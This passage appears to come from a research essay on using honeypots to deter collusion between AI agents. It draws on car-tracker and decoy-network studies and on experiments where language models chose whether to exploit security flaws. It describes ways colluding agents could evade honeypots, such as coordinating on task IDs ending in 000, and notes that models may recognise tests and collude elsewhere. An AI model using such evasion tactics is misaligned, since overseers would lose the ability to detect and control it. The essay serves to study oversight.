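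The agents can avoid the problem by acting rarely but at the same time. For example, both could act only on tasks whose identification number ends in 000. Each would then find the other ready whenever it acted, and the deterrence budget would return to 85,000 honeypots. The agents would have to agree on such a rule without alerting the overseer, although copies of the same model might arrive at it independently. An overseer that discovered the rule could give its honeypots numbers that also end in 000. The colluders would then act at ε = 1 on those tasks, and with the weak signal, 14 honeypots would give a 95% chance of catching one of them.

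## Whether people and AI models respond as the model predicts

The thresholds are based on the assumption that a colluder weighs the odds. Evidence on whether people or AI models do this comes from car thieves, professional hackers and language models playing a simple game for points. None of them faced quite the same gamble as the colluder, but each case tests part of it.

### Hidden trackers in cars

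Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden inside a car. If the owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside shows which cars have one, so to a thief a tracked car is like a perfectly realistic honeypot, with Λ = 1.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied car theft as Lojack spread from Massachusetts in 1986 to 12 American markets by the end of 1994. A summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), reports that theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach after Lojack arrived. These before-and-after changes include the effect of anything else that happened in those years. Ayres and Levitt estimate that every three Lojacks in a central city prevented one theft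 a year. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, which makes a general fall in crime a less likely explanation.

These results came from fitting trackers to only 1.5% to 2% of cars, according to *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008). In a city with 10,000 cars, 200 trackers would therefore have prevented about 67 thefts a year.

The threshold formula does not predict such a large effect. Even if stealing a tracked car meant certain capture, tracking 2% of cars would deter only thieves who stood to lose at least 49 times what they could gain. Capture was not certain, and the arrest rate was three times as high for tracked cars as for others, so tracking 2% of cars raised the average risk of arrest by only about 4%, for example from 5% to 5.2%.

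Thieves may have overestimated the number of trackers. But many thieves sold to chop shops, which take stolen cars apart for parts, and a tracker could lead the police to the shop. In Gonzalez-Navarro's model, every car that a shop processes adds a separate chance of discovery, and a discovered shop loses its profits. If 2% of cars have trackers, a shop that handles 50 cars a year has a 64% chance of receiving at least one tracked car that year.

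This is close to the burglar's problem, in which being caught wipes out earlier gains. By that formula, if every tracker led the police to the shop, it would do best to stop after about 49 cars. Trackers would then restrain large shops without affecting small ones. That fits a fall in theft of between a fifth and a half better than a threshold that stops everyone.

Some of the fall may have come from closing chop shops rather than from deterrence. NBER reports that Lojack helped break up 53 of them in Los Angeles alone, and a closed shop can't buy stolen cars, even if the risk of getting caught would not have deterred its owners. Honeypots could also both remove some colluders and discourage others, and a fall in collusion would not show how much each effect contributed.

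A tracked car is a real car, so nobody had to make it realistic. The closest equivalent for AI agents is secretly monitoring real interactions. The Lojack results are good evidence that people respond when they can't tell which opportunities are dangerous, but they don't show that an overseer can build decoys that are as hard to recognise as tracked cars.

### When thieves know which cars to avoid

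In Mexico, Ford installed Lojack for free in some new models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, measured the effect using insurers' theft records from 1999 to 2004. The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, which meant about 119 fewer thefts a year. But thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without Lojack, which offset 18% of the reduction. There was no clear shift towards other models.

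In the United States, owners without Lojack benefited because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it, whereas in Mexico some of them became more attractive targets. If agents can recognise the monitored channels, their overseer should expect some collusion to move to other channels, as theft did in Mexico. Even so, about four fifths of the reduction in theft there remained after counting the thefts that moved. That is far better than the worst case for announced crackdowns, in which all the collusion moves. But car thieves may have found moving harder than software agents would, since they had to find the right model in another state.

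The estimate compares theft before and after Lojack, allowing for trends in each state. Gonzalez-Navarro could not simply use other states as a comparison group, because thefts might have moved there. Anything else that changed the theft of these car models at the same time could therefore have affected the result.

The 2008 version of the study contains a rough test of the threshold. The share of these cars with working Lojack coverage fell from 100% when new to 40% at three years old, yet the effect on theft stayed roughly constant. A threshold below 40% would produce this pattern, but so would thieves who knew which models came with Lojack but not how many owners had let the service lapse. The 2008 version also estimated much more displacement than the published article, so its details deserve some caution.

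### Hackers who knew about decoys

Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the Tularosa study, an experiment in which professional hackers, of the kind organisations hire to test their security, spent a day exploring and attacking a simulated company network. Every network had 50 real machines, and about half of the networks also had 50 decoys. The decoys answered scans much as real machines did, but every attack on them failed. The researchers told about half of the participants that the network might contain deception, whether or not it did.

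| | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful attacks each reported, on average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Average alerts from one common attack on real machines | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |

Decoys clearly hindered the attackers, most of all those who had received the warning. *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, a dissertation that reanalysed the network traffic, supports this conclusion, but it used the same participants, so it isn't independent confirmation.

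The warning did not work by making people careful. Among participants who faced decoys, those who received the warning chose an average of 3.42 decoys as targets for a common attack tool, compared with 1.7 for the others. They also set off their first decoy alarm sooner, after about 12 minutes rather than 21. One of them wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception."

In the colluder's model, a warning raises the estimated share of honeypots and makes accepting less attractive. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think this warning had the opposite effect because it was vague, which made people want to find out what the deception was. In an earlier pilot study, the researchers specifically told experts to expect decoys, and the experts slowed down. According to an account published by USENIX, a computing association, the experts also avoided machines that ran Windows XP and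 concentrated on Windows 7, although both groups contained real machines and decoys, so the operating system did not help them tell which were which.

Participants also lost only time when they attacked a decoy. With L close to zero, the threshold is close to 100%, so the model predicts that a network with 50% decoys would not deter them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people respond to a serious penalty. It does suggest that an overseer that announces honeypots but doesn't penalize attacks on them may attract curious agents instead of deterring them.

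The results are more informative about realism. Half of the machines in the networks with decoys were decoys, so an attacker who couldn't tell them apart would direct about half of its commands at decoys. Of the commands that named a machine's address, 52% targeted decoys, which corresponds to a Λ of about 0.9. By this measure, the professionals did no better than chance against fairly simple decoys. Decoys received only 35% of the network packets, but this probably overstates how well the attackers could tell the difference, because a successful attack on a real machine leads to further traffic. Some decoys also looked more vulnerable than the real machines, which would have drawn attackers towards them.

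For participants who received the warning but faced no decoys, the warning was a bluff. They reported fewer successful attacks than the control group (4.8 versus 8.4), but the alerts in the last row of the table were almost the same for both groups. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues compared the groups on many measures and reported only the statistically significant pairwise differences, so the evidence that a bluff works on its own is weak.

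### Language models at a known threshold

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, tested language models on a bet much closer to the colluder's. (They are a different team from Xu, Chen and colleagues, who studied the honeypot ratio.) In each round, a model either exploited a security flaw or reported it. Reporting always earned 10 points. Exploiting earned 100 points if the model got away with it and lost 100 if security caught it.

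Relative to reporting, the gain G is 90 and the loss L is 110. The formula that gives a threshold of 41% in the running example gives 90/200, or 45%, here. A model that maximized its expected points using the true probability of detection would always exploit below 45% and always report above it.

The researchers set the probability of detection at 11 levels from 0% to 100%. At each level, they ran six models for 50 rounds and repeated this ten times. The models could see the results of the previous ten rounds. The main measure was how often the models exploited the flaw in the final 20 rounds.

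Each model played under three sets of instructions. The overconfident version told the model that it was a hacker, that the risk was below 10%, and that it rarely changed its mind even after failures. The pessimistic version told it that it was a cautious security researcher and that the risk was above 90%. The "conflicted" version told it to estimate the risk from its own results, but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%.

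The overconfident models exploited the flaw almost every time, even when security caught every attempt, while the pessimistic models almost never did, even when there was no risk. Only the conflicted models responded to the actual risk. They exploited the flaw less often as detection became more likely, but they did not switch sharply at 45% and often continued to some extent above that level.

A rational learner with such a short memory would also show this gradual decline, rather than the sharp switch that Xu and colleagues attribute to a rational learner. Suppose an agent looks at ten attempts and exploits the flaw again only if security caught fewer than 45% of them. Chance variation in the ten results alone would produce a gradual decline.

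| True probability of detection | Chance that the agent exploits again |
|---|---|
| 20% | 97% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 40% | 63% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 5% |

A short memory could also explain why some models kept trying when detection was very likely. An agent that reports ten times in a row can no longer see any failed attempts. If it then tries once, fails and goes back to reporting for ten rounds, and keeps repeating this cycle, it tries to exploit the flaw in one round in 11, or about 9% of rounds, even though it never succeeds.

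Averages can also hide a sharp switch. If an AI model exploits the flaw in five of ten runs, it may be choosing at random every time, or it may have settled on exploiting in those five and on reporting in the rest. The gradual curve is therefore weak evidence against the AI model weighing the odds, and it doesn't confirm that the model does so.

### What the models believed

Xu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the other two sets of instructions. In their theory, an agent can hold only a certain range of beliefs about the risk, and it chooses the one that best fits what it has seen. If the whole range lies below the threshold, no amount of failure will deter the agent. They recommend that developers shape what an agent can believe instead of relying on rewards and penalties.

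If colluders had beliefs like this, honeypots would lose much of their value. Suppose a colluder with the payoffs of the running example never believes that more than 30% of offers are honeypots. At a true share of 60%, it expects to gain 3.9 from each offer but loses 7.2 on average. Adding honeypots would catch it sooner but never persuade it to decline.

The experiment doesn't show that models have such fixed beliefs of their own, because the researchers wrote the beliefs into the instructions. The pessimistic version also said that safety was the model's highest priority, and the overconfident version cast the model as a hacker. A model could follow either role without calculating anything. Testing the same risk estimates without the roles would show how much the beliefs alone mattered.

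In the theory, an agent that believes the risk is high always reports, so it can't learn from experience whether it was right. This helps the overseer, because an agent that declines every offer won't notice if the honeypots disappear. The protection lasts only until one agent tries an offer and tells the others.

A second experiment by Xu and colleagues tested how the same six models learn from rewards. A user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model either agreed or corrected the user. Each choice earned a point with a fixed probability that the model had to discover. When correcting earned a point more than half the time and agreeing did so less than half the time, the models settled on correcting. When both earned a point more than half the time, the models often got stuck agreeing, and results varied widely between runs. When both earned a point less than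 half the time, the models kept switching.

Xu and colleagues say this happens because the models treat agreement and honesty as opposite ends of one scale, so evidence for one counts as evidence against the other. A simpler rule, repeating whatever earned a point and changing after a failure, would produce much the same pattern. Agents that learn this way respond to their most recent results, and the announced share of honeypots may have little effect on them. But if the overseer shuts down every agent that accepts a honeypot, none of those agents can learn from it. Agents would have to learn from training or from other agents' experience instead.

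All six models predate 2026, and several are smaller, cheaper versions of their developers' models. Newer models may follow the odds more closely. The penalty was only a loss of points, and the game continued afterwards, so the experiment can't show how a model would respond to the threat of shutdown.

### How many honeypots a gradual response requires

An overseer can allow for agents that respond only roughly to the chance of a honeypot. A common way to do this is to set the odds that an agent accepts an offer to e^(V/τ), where V is the expected value of accepting and τ measures how noisy the agent's choices are. As τ approaches zero, the agent switches sharply between accepting and refusing at the threshold where V is zero. In the running example with perfectly realistic honeypots, V is 15 − 37h. The table uses an invented τ of 5.

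| Honeypot share | Expected value of accepting | Chance of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +7.6 | 82% |
| 41% | −0.2 | 49% |
| 60% | −7.2 | 19% |
| 80% | −14.6 | 5% |

At the threshold, this agent still accepts about half of all offers. To reduce that to 5%, the overseer needs about 80% of offers to be honeypots, or four per genuine opportunity. That is six times the number that would deter a perfectly consistent colluder. The overseer could get the same result with the original 0.68 honeypots per opportunity by raising the loss L from 22 to about 58, if agents respond to the larger penalty as the formula assumes.

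These errors don't depend on how realistic the honeypots are, unlike the mistakes of a colluder that misreads its signal. They also make agents decline some offers that would have benefited them, so below the threshold, noise reduces collusion.

### Telling deterrence from other reasons to decline

Suppose an overseer plants honeypots and its agents decline nearly all of them. The agents may have weighed the odds that an offer was a honeypot, but they may also have refused because they were trained not to collude, or not noticed the offer at all. Others may have recognised the honeypots as tests, which models can often do, and would accept a genuine offer.

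If the agents decline because of their training, they will probably keep declining after the overseer removes the honeypots. If they decline because the honeypots deter them, removing the honeypots will bring collusion back. If they decline because they recognise the honeypots, they may already be colluding elsewhere.

An overseer can distinguish some of these cases by changing the payoffs without changing the offer itself. Unless noted, the next table assumes perfectly realistic honeypots, payoffs from the running example, and agents that know the honeypot share and the penalty.

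| Agent | No honeypots | 30% honeypots, L = 22 | 30% honeypots, L = 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the odds | accepts | accepts | declines |
| Refuses to collude on any terms | declines | declines | declines |
| Believes that honeypots are very rare | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Doubling L lowers the threshold from 41% to 25%, so only an agent that weighs the odds changes its answer between the last two columns. Suppose 60 agents in 100 always refuse, 30 weigh the odds and 10 always accept. With 30% honeypots and L = 44, 90 agents decline. An overseer that ran only this test might credit the honeypots with stopping all 90, although they stopped only the 30 that weigh the odds.

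An overseer could make a similar comparison by varying G, which might be easier because it can stage a more tempting offer without changing how it treats the agents it catches. At 50% honeypots and L = 22, an agent that weighs the odds declines an offer worth 15 and accepts one worth 30. An agent that refuses both is probably not reacting to the odds, unless it thinks the larger offer is more likely to be a trap.

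Such tests work only if the agents believe the stated payoffs, and an agent that suspects a test may not believe them. To avoid relying on statements, the overseer could apply different penalties to different groups of agents and let them learn about past cases. That would take longer and would subject some agents to a penalty the overseer expects to be too weak.

Agents' wrong beliefs about partners also complicate the results. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) included trials in which an agent looking for a fellow conspirator had none. Models differed substantially in how well they judged whether they had one, though the others present were ordinary colleagues, not honeypots. An agent that too readily believes it has a partner may accept a honeypot even when the share of honeypots is high enough to deter a better-informed agent. An agent that never believes it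 has a partner will decline genuine offers too, which will look like deterrence even if the overseer has planted no honeypots.
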